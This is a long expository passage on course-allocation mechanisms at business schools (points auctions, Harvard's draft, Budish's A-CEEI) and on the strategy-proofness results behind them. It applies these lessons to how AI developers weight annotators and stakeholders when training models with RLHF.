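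Wharton's former auction was more elaborate than Michigan's, but its points also had no value outside the system. According to Budish and Kessler, it began with a Vickrey auction, in which winners pay a price set by the losing bids. In later rounds, students could buy and sell seats for points. When people pay real money for a single item in a Vickrey auction, they do best to bid what the item is worth to them. This didn't hold for Wharton's students, for the same reason that Alice's honest bids failed. Budish and Kessler write that the auction had the problems with efficiency, fairness and incentives that theory predicted.

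### Bids and rankings at Michigan

In *A Field Experiment on Course Bidding at Business Schools*, Krishna and Ünver (2005) studied one round of bidding at Michigan's business school to find out how much harm the double use of bids did. In the spring of 2004, 535 students each had 1,000 points to bid on 135 class sections. Within hours of bidding closing, before anyone knew the results, the researchers emailed the students to ask them to rank the sections they had bid on. They received 489 replies.

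In 375 of those replies, about three quarters, the student's ranking did not match the order of their bids. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the email listed each student's sections from highest bid to lowest, so numbering them in order would have produced a perfect match. Ties are a bigger problem, because many students bid the same amount on several sections, and the most common bid was a single point. A lottery ordered the tied bids, and Krishna and Ünver counted a ranking as a match only if it followed that order. Some of the 375 rankings may therefore have differed only from the lottery's order, so the number of students who deliberately bid more on a course they liked less was probably below 375.

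Krishna and Ünver then ran the same bids through both rules. They counted a schedule as clearly better only if it had at least as many credits and every replacement was a section the student had ranked higher.

| Result of adding rankings to the bids | Students |
|---|---|
| Same schedule | 366 |
| Clearly better schedule | 101 |
| Clearly worse schedule | 2 |
| Unclear | 20 |

The two students who lost had been lucky under the old rule. Their low bids got them into courses because higher bidders, like Chloe, were stuck in courses they liked less. Redrawing the tie-breaking lottery 1,000 times gave almost the same totals.

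One student in five is a large share to harm by not asking one extra question. The share is much smaller than three in four mainly because only 25 of the 135 sections filled up, and a misleading bid does no damage when there are enough seats for everyone. Some of the 101 students could also have fixed their schedules later, since Michigan allowed two weeks for adding and dropping courses, though half-semester courses lasted only seven weeks.

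The comparison assumes that students would have made the same bids under the new rule. They would probably have bid differently, like the student who moves from 501 and 500 to 300 and 701, so the 101 measures the harm from treating bids as preferences, not the full effect of switching rules. Krishna and Ünver assumed that the preferences of students who hadn't replied to the email matched their bids, which if anything favours the old rule.

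The published version, *Improving the Efficiency of Course Bidding at Business Schools* (2008), adds laboratory experiments. Students in groups of nine bid 303 points on six imaginary courses and could take up to three. The researchers knew exactly what each course was worth to each student because they paid students according to the courses they got. One participant's favourite was worth 85 cents, and a one-point bid had been enough to get it in past years. Three popular courses were worth 80 cents each, and in the past a bid of 100 points had won a seat in one of them 75% of the time. As in the five-course example, anyone who won all three popular courses would miss the favourite. The rule with separate rankings was again more efficient.

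### Harvard's draft

A draft uses no points, so students can't overbid, but they can still misreport their preferences. At Harvard Business School, each second-year student needed ten courses and submitted one ranked list. A computer put the students in random order and gave each in turn the highest course on her list that still had a seat. It did this for ten rounds, reversing the order each time.

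Consider a two-round version, with Ana, Ben and Chloe choosing two courses each and two seats in every course. Their real preferences are:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Negotiation | Venture Capital | Statistics | Tax Law |
| Ben | Venture Capital | Negotiation | Statistics | Tax Law |
| Chloe | Negotiation | Statistics | Tax Law | Venture Capital |

If everyone is honest, Ana and Chloe take both seats in Negotiation in the first round, and Ben takes Venture Capital. In the second round Ben wants Negotiation, but it is full, so he settles for Statistics.

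Suppose Ben puts Negotiation at the top of his list, although he prefers Venture Capital. If he is first or second in the random order, he gets a seat in Negotiation. Venture Capital still has a seat for him in the second round, because only he and Ana want it, so he gets his two favourite courses. If he is last in the order, Negotiation is full when his turn comes, and he gets Venture Capital and Statistics, the same courses he would have got with an honest list. The false list therefore gives him a two-thirds chance of a better schedule at no risk.

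This leaves Ana and Chloe worse off. When everyone was honest, each was certain to get her two favourite courses, but now each has a one in three chance of missing Negotiation.

Ben's trick has a simple general version. A student takes her ten favourite courses and moves the ones that will fill up ahead of the ones that won't, keeping her honest order within each group. Budish and Cantillon, whose paper Ben's example comes from, prove that she never does worse this way than with her honest list, if she is right about which courses will fill up and is too small a part of the class to affect this herself. The trick is no less useful in a larger class, because Ben would face the same problem with 900 students.

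Choosing the order of the popular courses is riskier. A student may rank her favorite below another popular course that is filling up faster, and then lose her favorite to someone who would rather have the course she got. Budish and Cantillon construct a case in which everyone's prospects are worse than if all had ranked honestly, yet no student could do better by being the only honest one.

### Three surveys and a real list

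In early May 2005, Harvard asked students to rank their five favourite courses, and about 460 did. After a trial run later that month, the school told everyone how oversubscribed each course was. Students submitted the lists that counted in July. The following January, after the school had settled schedules, Budish and Cantillon asked students again for their true preferences, and 163 answered.

Between May and July, demand changed significantly for 41 of the 83 courses that the researchers could compare. Among the 47 courses that hadn't filled up in the trial run, demand fell for 26 and rose for none. Among the 12 that were at least twice oversubscribed, it rose for seven and fell for none. Ben's trick would produce this pattern, but so would students learning that a course was popular and concluding that it must be good.

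The January answers help separate the two explanations, because students who had learned something should have kept their new opinions, while students who were gaming the draft should have gone back to their old ones. Demand in January differed significantly from demand in May for only 16% of the courses, so most of the change looks temporary. That low figure may be partly because fewer students answered, which makes differences harder to detect. Demand was still higher for four of the 12 most oversubscribed courses, so some students may really have come to like them.

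Individual lists support the same conclusion. About 82% of the students submitted a July list that made sense as a strategic response to the draft, given the preferences they had stated in May. Most of the others seem to have changed their minds about a course or misjudged how popular it would be. The main weakness in this evidence is that the school used the May poll to adjust the size of some courses. That gave students some reason to exaggerate in May, but much less than they had in July.

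### What the gaming cost

Budish and Cantillon simulated the draft thousands of times, once with the July lists and once with lists rebuilt from the students' honest answers. In the rebuilt lists, they had to take everything below the top five from the July lists, which probably made the gaming look milder than it was.

| | Honest lists | Actual lists |
|---|---|---|
| Students who get their favourite course | 83% | 60% |
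| Average rank of the courses in a schedule (5.5 is best) | 7.76 | 8.35 |
| Round in which the 12 most oversubscribed courses fill, on average | 3.78 | 2.61 |

The gaming left 45% of students worse off and 5% better off, whatever we assume about how much more a student liked one course than the next. For nearly all the rest, the answer depended on such assumptions. The losers outnumber the winners because nobody can exaggerate a first choice. A student whose favourite course is popular already has it at the top of her list, so she can't move it any higher when other people move it to the top of theirs. Two courses were the true favourites of 50% of students, but 68% listed one of them first. About a quarter of the seats in those two courses went to students whose true favourite was another course.

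The gaming also misallocated seats. On average, the researchers found swaps involving 84% of students and 15% of all seats that would have helped everyone who took part. The swaps most clearly due to gaming involved 6% of seats. If students had submitted honest lists, no such one-for-one swaps would have existed.

A rule that nobody can game would not necessarily have been better for Harvard. Even with students gaming it, the draft did better on average than random serial dictatorship, the obvious alternative. The dictatorship's results would also have been more unequal. About 29% of students would have received all ten of their favourite courses, compared with 1% in the gamed draft, but 17% would have had a schedule with an average rank worse than 12, compared with 1% in the draft.

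A formula shows how much difference callousness can make. Suppose a large number of students each need m courses, every course has one seat, there are just enough seats, and preferences are random. If all students are honest, the share who get their favourite course is close to

1 − 1/(2m) in the draft, and 1/2 in the dictatorship.

With ten courses each, the figures are 95% and 50%. At Harvard, popular courses and gaming removed much, but not all, of the draft's advantage.

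Harvard's students therefore lost a good deal by gaming the draft, and would have lost about as much again under a rule that made gaming pointless. They would have done better than under either if everyone had been honest in the draft, but the school couldn't get honesty just by asking, because students like Ben would still have had a reason to lie. Later work has looked for rules between the draft and one that makes gaming pointless. In the version of their study published in 2012, Budish and Cantillon designed a new draft that reduces the harm from gaming.

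### Ratings that carry influence

An AI developer repeats the registrar's mistake if it uses the same number to learn what people want and to decide how much influence they have. Suppose a stakeholder has 100 points to spread over a list of principles, and the developer adopts the principles with the most points. She cares most about privacy but expects it to win easily, so she puts all her points on a principle about whether the model should volunteer medical advice, where she expects a closer vote. If the developer also treats her points as a measure of importance, and uses them to decide which principle should win when the two conflict, the model will learn to favour the one she cares about less.

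Averaging also tempts people to exaggerate, as with the 60 people who could report 10 to get the setting they wanted, 6. On a scale from 1 to 7, someone who wants a 5 may say 7 if she expects others to give low ratings, but someone who wants a 7 can't go any higher. As with first choices at Harvard, exaggeration makes people with mild opinions look like people with strong ones, so the scale no longer shows how strongly people feel, which was the reason for using it.

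Sönmez and Ünver's remedy is harder to apply when everyone shares one model. Chloe has no reason to lie in her ranking because it only decides which of the available seats she takes. But any extra answer that the developer uses to choose a shared model affects everyone, so people have a reason to distort that answer too. Copying the food banks may work better. If a standing panel had to make one budget of points last through many decisions, exaggerating now would leave its members with less influence later. They could still save points by staying quiet about a principle they expected others to support.

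This is a prediction from course bidding, and it won't apply equally to everyone who gives feedback. A contractor who is paid per comparison and will never use the model gains little by exaggerating and may gain more by rushing. An advocacy group campaigning for a particular policy has a strong incentive to give the most extreme ratings on the scale.

A developer could test for exaggeration by asking all raters the same questions but telling them different things about how their answers will be used. It would tell a random half that their answers will help train a model, and the other half that only researchers will use them. More extreme answers from the first group would suggest exaggeration, but those raters might just be taking more care.

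Showing some raters the current average would reveal more. Raters who learn from others should move towards it, while those who want to influence the result should move away from it to pull the average back to where they want it. Tired raters shouldn't move consistently in either direction. At Harvard, learning and gaming both pushed up demand for popular courses, which is why Budish and Cantillon needed the January poll. A later survey that doesn't affect the result would help here too, because some people may move away from the average out of contrariness or because it made them think again. Strategic raters should return to their original answers once their answers no longer count.

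The developer should then calculate the AI objective twice, once from the answers that had influence and once from the answers that didn't, and check which groups do worse under the first version. Many raters might exaggerate without changing the result much, just as Michigan students' misjudgments of prices had little effect when the courses never filled. If the difference is large, the developer still needs to compare the gamed rule with a real alternative, because the most obvious alternative to Harvard's draft was worse.

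## Equal budgets and prices as a rule of aggregation

In the points auctions, students had to turn their preferences into bids, and the registrar then tried to read the preferences back out of the bids. Budish proposed a mechanism in 2008 that keeps the artificial money but takes the bidding away from students. Approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (A-CEEI) asks them only which schedules they prefer. A computer then sets the prices and buys each student's courses for her, in four steps:

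1. Each student ranks the schedules she could take, leaving out any with clashing courses or missing prerequisites.
2. The mechanism gives each student a budget. The budgets are nearly equal, but no two are the same, and a lottery decides who gets slightly more.
3. The computer looks for a price for every course such that, if each student buys the best schedule she can afford, the seats students want nearly match the seats available.
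4. Each student gets that schedule.

Alice's honest bids all failed in the auction. Under A-CEEI, she would have got the best courses her points could buy. The prices would also have differed, because the computer would have based them on what students wanted to buy with their whole budgets, not on their bids.

### Two diamonds and two rocks

Budish illustrates the problem with two people, here called Maya and Leo, who are dividing two diamonds and two rocks. Each can have at most two items, and the value of a pair is the sum of its points. Suppose Maya's budget is 1.02, Leo's is 1.00, and the computer has found the prices in the last row.

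| | Big diamond (D) | Small diamond (d) | Big rock (R) | Small rock (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points to Maya | 70 | 25 | 3 | 2 |
| Points to Leo | 52 | 40 | 5 | 3 |
| Price | 1.01 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

Maya can't afford both diamonds, which cost 1.91, or the big diamond with the big rock, which cost 1.11. Her best affordable pair is the big diamond and the small rock, for exactly 1.02. Leo can't afford the big diamond, so he buys the small diamond and the big rock for exactly 1.00. Every item has one buyer.

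With budgets of exactly 1.00 each, no prices would work. Both people would rather have the big diamond on its own than any pair without it. If it costs 1.00 or less, both would buy it, and if it costs more, neither can. Segal-Halevi, in *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes*, notes that the same problem can arise with two people and a single item. If the budgets differ slightly, the big diamond's price can fall between them, so that only one person can afford it.

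Maya's extra 0.02 gets her the big diamond, but not both diamonds. Leo prefers either diamond to the two rocks together, so he will buy one if he can. Maya can get both only if Leo can't afford either, which means each must cost more than 1.00 and she would need more than 2.00 for the pair. Raising her budget from 1.02 to 1.90 therefore wouldn't change which outcomes are possible.

Other prices can produce a different outcome. If the prices are 1.005, 0.99, 0.015 and 0.01, Maya can afford both the better diamond and the better rock (D and R), Leo can afford only d and r, and everything sells again. Budish's mechanism chooses at random among the prices that match supply and demand most closely, so luck can affect the result even after the lottery for budgets.

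Random serial dictatorship is the same rule with very unequal budgets. Budish shows that if students take up to k courses each, a dictatorship results when each student's budget is k + 1 times that of the next student in line. With two items each, Maya would have a budget of 3.00 and Leo 1.00. If diamonds cost 1.50 each and rocks 0.50, Maya takes both diamonds and Leo gets the rocks. With ten students and five courses each, the first student's budget would be about ten million times the last student's.

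But the two rules give the same results when everyone needs only one item, even if budgets are nearly equal. Whoever has a slightly larger budget gets the best item, and the loser has nothing else to spend her money on. Near-equal budgets protect people only when there are several things to divide, just as proportionality needed several decisions.

### What Budish proved

The formal definition measures how far an outcome is from a perfect market. For each course j, the clearing error is

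z_j = seats demanded − seats available,

except that empty seats in a free course don't count as an error, because nobody wants them even at a price of zero. Empty seats in a course with a positive price do count, since a student who couldn't afford the course might have wanted one. With M courses, the total clearing error is

√(z₁² + z₂² + … + z_M²).

Squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones with the same sum. Four courses that are each three seats over capacity give a total error of 6 (the square root of the summed squares), while one course that is 12 seats over gives 12.

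A set of schedules, budgets and prices is an (α, β)-approximate competitive equilibrium from equal incomes if:

- every student has her favourite schedule among those she can afford;
- the total clearing error is at most α;
- every budget is between 1 and 1 + β.

If α and β are both zero, the market clears perfectly with equal budgets. Maya and Leo's outcome has α = 0 and β = 0.02.

Budish's theorem says that for any preferences, and any β above zero, there are prices with a total clearing error of at most

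√(kM/2),

where k is the largest number of courses a student can take. In one semester at Harvard Business School, students took five courses from about 50, so the bound is about 11. That could mean one class with 11 students too many, or 13 classes that are each off by three, out of about 4,500 seats. For Wharton, Budish and colleagues use a cautious case with eight courses per student and 300 courses. The bound is then about 35, which allows every course to be off by two seats, or 48 courses to be off by five.

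The bound doesn't depend on the number of students, so a school that doubled its enrolment and its class sizes would have the same bound, spread over twice as many seats. The guarantee is useless in very small problems. For Maya and Leo the bound is 2, which is also the error from selling none of the four items.

The proof shows why tiny differences between budgets help so much. Suppose hundreds of students have 1,000 points each and the same favourite schedule, which costs 999. If its price rises to 1,001, they all have to switch at once, perhaps to completely different schedules, and a badly overfull course becomes empty. If their budgets are instead 1,000, 1,002, 1,004 and so on, they drop out one at a time as the price rises.

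Budish then uses a fixed-point theorem, which guarantees that certain adjustment processes have a resting point. It shows that some prices would clear the market exactly if students on the edge of affording a schedule could take a blend of two schedules. But each has to take one or the other. The budgets can be arranged so that no more than M students are on the edge. When one of them swaps k courses for k different ones, demand changes by one seat in each of 2k courses, a distance of √(2k). In the worst case, the perfect outcome lies at the centre of an M-dimensional cube with sides of that length, and the possible outcomes are its corners. The distance from the centre to each corner is √(2k) × √M / 2, which equals √(kM/2).

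Budish also constructs cases in which no prices can do better than this. The preferences in these cases are odd. For example, one student's first choice is three particular courses together, and her second choice is the fourth course by itself. Real preferences may therefore allow smaller errors.

### Finding the prices

The theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist but gives no practical way to find them. Othman, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein (2013) proved in *The Complexity of Fairness through Equilibrium* that finding them is PPAD-complete. PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find.

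A rough analogy for such a problem is a building in which no room has more than two doors. A visitor starts in a room with only one door. If she keeps walking without turning back, she must end up in another room with one door, because the building is finite and her path can't loop back on itself. But she may have to walk through more rooms than any computer could check, and nobody knows a shortcut that works in every building.

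"Complete" means that A-CEEI is as hard as any other problem in the class. A method that could always find the prices quickly could also quickly find Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies in a game where no player would gain by changing only their own. Budish and colleagues report that computer scientists generally agree no such method exists.

Othman and colleagues proved their result by designing courses so that the price of one can be calculated from the prices of others. Suppose 100 students with budgets of about 1 want courses X and Y together and nothing else. Y has 50 seats, and X costs 0.30. Then Y has to cost about 0.70, so that only the students with slightly larger budgets can afford both. If Y costs clearly more, none of the students can buy the pair and Y is empty. If Y costs clearly less, all 100 buy the pair and Y is 50 over capacity. The price of Y therefore has to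 be about one minus the price of X. By linking many such courses, Othman and colleagues can encode a very hard calculation in student preferences, and anyone who finds the prices has solved it.

Beating the guaranteed error is also hard. They prove that it is NP-hard to tell a case with perfect prices from one where every outcome has roughly the guaranteed error. Rubinstein's *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2015) extended the PPAD result to looser approximations, so accepting a somewhat rougher answer doesn't remove the difficulty.

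These results cover the worst case, in which preferences are constructed to encode calculations, and students don't choose courses that way. A simple search repeatedly raises the prices of overfull courses and lowers the prices of underfilled ones. Othman and colleagues report that its errors are often much smaller than the theorem's bound but sometimes exceed it. Wharton uses this kind of search as the first of three stages, and researchers have since developed a faster algorithm.

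The difficulty means that a school can't promise in advance how good its prices will be, but it can check them afterwards. Given the budgets, prices and reports, a computer can work out each student's best affordable schedule and count the seats those schedules would fill, which is far less work than searching for the prices.

### Scores without a common scale

Budish's A-CEEI mechanism uses only the order in which each student ranks schedules, so it never compares one student's scores with another's. Wharton's students enter scores instead of ranking every schedule, but the software uses the scores only to work out each student's ranking. A student who multiplied all her scores by ten would have the same ranking, the same budget and the same schedule.

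A rule that maximizes the sum of everyone's scores can favor people who report larger numbers. With the points in the table, it gives Maya D and r and gives Leo d and R, for a total of 117. If Leo multiplies his scores by ten, he gets both diamonds, and the total is 925. Without the limit of two items each, he would get everything.

Leo can still exaggerate if everyone's scores have to add up to 100. If he reports 97 for the big diamond and 1 for each other item, the rule gives him D and r, which are worth 55 points to him, instead of the 45 points he would get by reporting truthfully. Equal totals also assume that everyone has the same amount at stake, which is an ethical judgment. Someone who cares a great deal about every item gets no more weight than someone who hardly cares about any.

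In early tests of Course Match, some students thought they could get around the limit of 100 points per course by assigning extra points to pairs of courses. Budish and colleagues explain that these students had overlooked the fact that "utilities are relative". The designers capped the extra points at 200 anyway, to avoid the misunderstanding.

Rankings of whole schedules contain some information about strength of feeling. Ana would rather have Negotiation and Tax Law than Venture Capital and Statistics. If the value of a schedule is the sum of the values of its courses, the gap between her first and second choices must be bigger than the gap between her third and fourth. A-CEEI can use this to select the courses she buys, but it can't compare how much she and Ben want Negotiation.

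Getting D and r instead of d and R is worth 44 extra points to Maya and only 10 to Leo. Nobody knows whether a point means the same to both of them, but if it does, Maya should always get the big diamond. A-CEEI gives it to whoever has the larger budget, and when that is Leo, their total falls from 117 points to 83.

*Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025) criticizes A-CEEI on grounds that don't require comparing scores between people. Before the budget lottery, each student has some chance of getting each schedule. Students could sometimes trade these chances so that everyone had better odds by their own rankings. A student may also prefer someone else's odds to her own.

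### Budgets as explicit weights

If scores can't determine whose claim counts for more, something else must, and A-CEEI uses budgets, which the school sets before it looks at anyone's preferences. Budish notes that a school could assign the slightly larger budgets by lottery, seniority or grades. The school can also make the differences between budgets much bigger.

Wharton's *Spring 2025 Course Match newsletter* (2024) lists a base budget of 5,000 tokens for second-year students and 4,000 for most first-years. The admissions website Clear Admit reports that students themselves agreed to this split, to help everyone get a chance at the courses they wanted during the two-year degree. Most students therefore have the smaller budget in their first year and the larger one in their second. The lottery for extra tokens affects budgets much less than seniority does. With 800 second-years, the luckiest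 gets 80 extra tokens, or 1.6% of the base budget.

Schools use budgets for other purposes too. According to Wharton's *Fall 2026 Course Match Newsletter* (2026), students who complete the school's stakeholder survey get 500 extra tokens in both the fall and the spring. This is more than six times the largest lottery bonus, and it doesn't depend on how much a student needs a course. In effect, the school rewards students for information by giving them priority in the allocation. According to Columbia Business School's *MBA Application Only Courses*, students who already have a place in certain selective courses lose 10% of their budget for 1.5 credits and 20% for 3 credits.

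People can see each of these decisions and argue about it. A first-year at Wharton who thinks 4,000 is unfair can propose another number without knowing how the computer searches for prices.

It is less obvious who should have a budget. In *Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes*, Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen ask what would be fair for two food banks that serve populations of different sizes. Equal budgets would treat the food banks equally, but budgets proportional to population would come closer to treating the people they serve equally. An AI developer faces the same choice if its stakeholders include countries, professions or advocacy groups as well as individuals.

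### Hidden weights in AI training

AI developers also decide how much each person's preferences count, often without saying so. In standard RLHF, every recorded comparison adds one term to the error that training is meant to reduce. A comparison doesn't record how strongly an annotator prefers an answer, so feeling strongly doesn't give an annotator more influence. But the number of comparisons works like a budget, because an annotator who answers ten times as many questions has about ten times the influence.

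Suppose 90 annotators make 10 comparisons each, and another 10 make 100 each. The second group is 10% of the people but supplies 1,000 of the 1,900 comparisons, or about 53%. If all the comparisons are between outputs A and B, and the two groups disagree, the reward model will favour the output that 90% of the annotators dislike. Each annotator in the second group has ten times the influence of one in the first because they did more work, whereas Wharton's survey bonus raises a student's budget by only a tenth.

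A developer could correct this by dividing the weight of each comparison by the number of comparisons its annotator made, which is easy if the developer has recorded who made each one. The correction won't always matter. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated one of its measures of annotators' answers first with equal weight for each pair of answers and then with equal weight for each annotator. The results differed by less than one point in every category.

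The choice of prompts has a similar effect. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) considers how total welfare would change if a developer gave slightly more weight to one person's answers on one question. If the model already maximized total welfare, the change would be zero for every person and question. RLHF ensures only that the changes average to zero, with people and questions weighted by how often they appear in the training data. Individual changes can still be large gains or losses.

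Some of the most important weights come from steps that look like data cleaning. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists choices developers have to make, including whether to recruit a representative group, whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers, and whether to preserve disagreement or average it out. Developers' published reasons for these choices are "often partial, implicit, or left entirely unstated". Removing an annotator is the same as setting her budget to zero. That is sensible if she was clicking at random, but not if she belongs to a minority whose views surprised the developer.

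Taking a majority vote on each comparison before training can also change the result. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many prominent projects do this. In the earlier example, where 60 people and 40 people ranked outputs A, B and C differently, training on everyone's comparisons made B the winner. After a majority vote on each pair, A wins because it beats both B and C. The vote removes the 40 people's preferences from the data on every pair where the two groups disagree.

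A developer could instead follow the schools and set the weights first, either weighting every stakeholder equally or giving extra weight to people whom a decision could harm. Budgets can carry over to a shared model, though course prices don't. In the earlier Lindahl example, with 60 supporters of A and 40 of B, equal budgets gave B a 40% chance. If each supporter of B had twice the budget of each supporter of A, B's chance would rise to about 57%. The developer would have to defend the doubling, but its effect would be clear to everyone.

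If the weights are explicit, groups will lobby for larger ones, so developers may find it easier to say that they simply trained on the data. But the data already gives some people more weight than others, and those with less can't object if they don't know about it.

Sometimes a developer doesn't know which groups its annotators belong to. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that comparisons alone can narrow down the possible sizes of groups with different preferences, and presents a training method that gives each group influence in proportion to its size. However, the method estimates the mix of people who answered, which may differ from the mix of people the model will affect. If a group made up a tenth of the stakeholders but a hundredth of the annotators, a developer could multiply the weight of that group's answers by ten, but the result would depend heavily on a few people. If nobody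 from the group took part, the developer would have no answers to reweight and would have to ask them.

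## When truthful reporting is the best policy

Explicit weights determine how much each person's answers count, but people can still answer dishonestly. Harvard's students gamed the draft, yet random serial dictatorship, which nobody can game, would have served them worse. Economists have proved that no rule lets schools fully escape this conflict between preventing gaming and serving students well.

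### Why bundles lead to dictators

A sequential dictatorship is like a serial dictatorship, but the order can depend on what earlier students took. For example, Ana might always go first, followed by Ben if she takes Negotiation and Chloe if she doesn't. Ana has no reason to lie, because she gets the schedule she wants whoever goes next. Ben and Chloe have no reason to lie either, because they can't influence the order.

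Szilvia Pápai proved in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Multiple Assignments* (2001) that a rule must work this way if it meets three conditions. The rule is strategy-proof, every possible assignment of courses results from some set of reports, and the rule is "nonbossy", meaning that a student can't change someone else's schedule without also changing her own.

Hatfield (2009), in *Strategy-proof, efficient, and nonbossy quota allocations*, reached the same conclusion for schools where each student must take an exact number of courses, under the conditions of strategy-proofness, Pareto efficiency and nonbossiness. The result holds even when preferences are so simple that swapping one course for a better-liked one always improves a schedule. The problem therefore arises even without awkward combinations like Munich's three trips across the city.

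Ehlers and Klaus (2003), in *Coalitional strategy-proof and resource-monotonic solutions for multiple assignment problems*, dropped the nonbossy condition and strengthened the truthfulness condition, so that no group of students can misreport together in a way that helps one member without hurting another. Sequential dictatorships are again the only efficient rules that qualify.

Pápai (2001), in *Strategyproof and Nonbossy Assignments*, an earlier version of the same work, points out that only bossy rules can avoid the result. Some of these rules are no improvement. Suppose Ana chooses first, and the order in which she ranks her two least favourite courses decides whether Ben or Chloe goes next. This rule is bossy, strategy-proof and efficient, but just as lopsided as a dictatorship. Ana could also help Ben by misreporting her ranking, which is the kind of joint lie that Ehlers and Klaus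 rule out.

A school could give up some efficiency instead. It could give each student one turn and let her take only two courses, say, so that the early students leave more for the rest. Students would still have no reason to lie, but some would want a third course that nobody else was taking. A second turn would let them take it, but it would also bring back Ben's trick from the Harvard draft, because what a student takes first would affect what is left when her next turn comes.

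### One outcome for everyone

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved the corresponding theorem for shared outcomes in the 1970s. It covers voting rules that pick one outcome without using chance, when at least three outcomes can win and voters may rank them in any order. Such a rule is strategy-proof only if one voter is a dictator, whose favourite always wins.

A dictator does more damage in setting an AI objective than in course allocation, because the other stakeholders have nothing left to choose. In course allocation, Ben can still choose from the seats that remain after Ana goes first.

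Dropping any one of the theorem's conditions may make truthful reporting the best policy. If only two outcomes are possible, a majority vote is strategy-proof, because voting for the one you like less can never help you. A developer could therefore hold separate votes on ten yes-or-no questions, as long as nobody's answer to one question depends on the result of another. But as in the earlier example, a united group of 60 can leave the other 40 with nothing.

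Proportional Approval Voting would give the 40 their share, but it creates an incentive for a different lie. If someone hides her approval of a decision that will pass anyway, the rule counts her as less satisfied than she is. The next decision she approves of then earns a full point instead of half a point, so she has more influence over it.

Using chance helps a little. Gibbard showed in 1978 that a strategy-proof rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only choose between two outcomes fixed in advance. A developer could draw one of 100 stakeholders at random and give everyone the model that person wants. Nobody would have a reason to lie, and a group of 40 who wanted the same model would have a 40% chance of getting it. But the public would have to live with whatever one randomly chosen person wanted.

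### The price-taker argument

The theorems about bundles don't rule out A-CEEI because it meets a weaker standard than strategy-proofness, which Azevedo and Budish (2019) define in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*. They relax the usual definition in two ways. Lying can bring some gain, but that gain must approach zero as the number of participants grows. The gain is also averaged over the reports that other people might make, so a mechanism can meet the standard even if a lie would pay off under some unlikely combination of reports.

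An auction with real money shows the difference between a rule that meets this standard and one that doesn't. Suppose a government sells bonds to thousands of bidders, each of whom wants one. One bidder values a bond at $100 and expects the lowest winning bid to be $90. If winners pay what they bid, she should bid just over $90 instead of her true value, even if a million more bidders join. If all winners pay the lowest winning bid, she can safely bid $100, because her bid will almost never set the price.

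The argument that Chloe should report honestly under A-CEEI works in the same way. It has four premises:

1. Her report doesn't affect her budget.
2. Her report doesn't affect the prices.
3. The computer buys whichever affordable schedule her report ranks highest.
4. She cares only about her own schedule, and her report can express what she wants.

If all four are true, a false report can only make the computer buy a different schedule that she could have had anyway.

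The first premise is true by design, since a lottery and seniority set the budgets. The third is also true by design, but the older rules didn't satisfy it. In the points auction, Chloe had bid enough for Bankruptcy, but the registrar gave her Private Equity. Budish found that neither Harvard's draft nor the points auctions met even the large-market standard, because their problem didn't depend on how many students took part.

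The fourth premise excludes some ordinary motives. A student who wants to be in the same class as a friend cares about more than her own schedule. Students also make mistakes in their reports.

The second premise is only approximately true. Suppose a seminar has ten seats and exactly ten students want it, including Chloe, who has 1,000 points. The seminar would fill at a price of either 0 or 500, but at 500 Chloe couldn't also afford a course that costs 700. If she falsely reports that she would take the seminar only together with that course, a price of 500 leaves a seat empty. That counts as a clearing error, which can lead the computer to look for a lower price.

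The trick is much riskier in a popular course with 100 seats and 500 students who want one. If Chloe drops out at the current price, the computer can fill her seat by lowering the price a point or two, because another student's budget will be just below the current price. Chloe then loses her seat and gains nothing. Having many students protects the rule because someone else can nearly always take the seat.

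### How large is large enough?

The proof that A-CEEI is strategy-proof in the large is indirect. It uses the fact that no student envies anyone with a smaller budget, because she could have afforded that person's schedule herself. Azevedo and Budish proved that every rule with this property is strategy-proof in the large. A student who lies is pretending to have different preferences, and in a large enough class, somebody else really has them. If lying got her a better schedule, she would envy that person when she reported truthfully, but this rule prevents such envy.

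The argument works only if every false report a student could make matches the report of someone else in the class. *Practical algorithms and experimentally validated incentives for equilibrium-based fair division (A-CEEI)* (Budish, Gao and colleagues, 2023) points out that this is a demanding condition. Under A-CEEI, a report is a ranking of every possible schedule. Ana and Ben chose from four courses, which make five possible pairs without the clash, and those pairs can be ranked in 120 ways. With ten courses, three per student and no clashes, there are 120 schedules, and the number of ways to rank them has 199 digits.

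The formal guarantee requires far more students than there are possible rankings, and Wharton has about 1,700 students. Simpler reporting formats reduce the number of possible reports, but Budish and colleagues say that this number is always much larger than the number of students. They call the formal results "meaningless" for classes of realistic size.

Students at real schools may still gain little by lying. The theorem gives a number of students that is enough, but a much smaller class may be enough in practice, as the example of the popular course suggests. A school has to find out by testing, since mathematics alone is unlikely to settle the question. The computer's search for prices is too complicated for anyone to work out how one false report would change its path. When Budish and colleagues had a computer look for profitable lies, it found few or none at two schools and a simple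 one at a third.

### Small influence and honest answers

Suppose a million people report how cautious they want a shared model to be, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer uses the average. Someone who wants a 6 but reports 10 raises the average by four millionths of a point. Her gain from lying shrinks toward zero as more people take part, so averaging is technically strategy-proof in the large.

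But the person rating caution has little reason to be honest either. Chloe has almost no influence on prices, but her report completely determines which schedule the computer buys for her, so a false or careless report can leave her with a worse one. The person rating caution loses nothing noticeable by rushing, copying a friend or exaggerating for the satisfaction of it. Nothing like the third premise keeps her honest, since exaggerating is the best use of whatever influence she has.

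The effects of individual exaggerations also add up. In the earlier example, 60 people who wanted a 6 could report 10 and cancel the influence of the 40 who wanted a 0. A group of 600,000 could do the same to 400,000 others, even though no single member would noticeably change the result. An organization that tells its supporters how to answer can have the same effect.

Having many annotators doesn't guarantee that each has little influence, either. In the earlier example, ten of 100 annotators supplied 53% of the comparisons, or about 5% each. By one common measure of concentration, 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares, these 100 annotators are equivalent to about 33 who all did the same amount of work.

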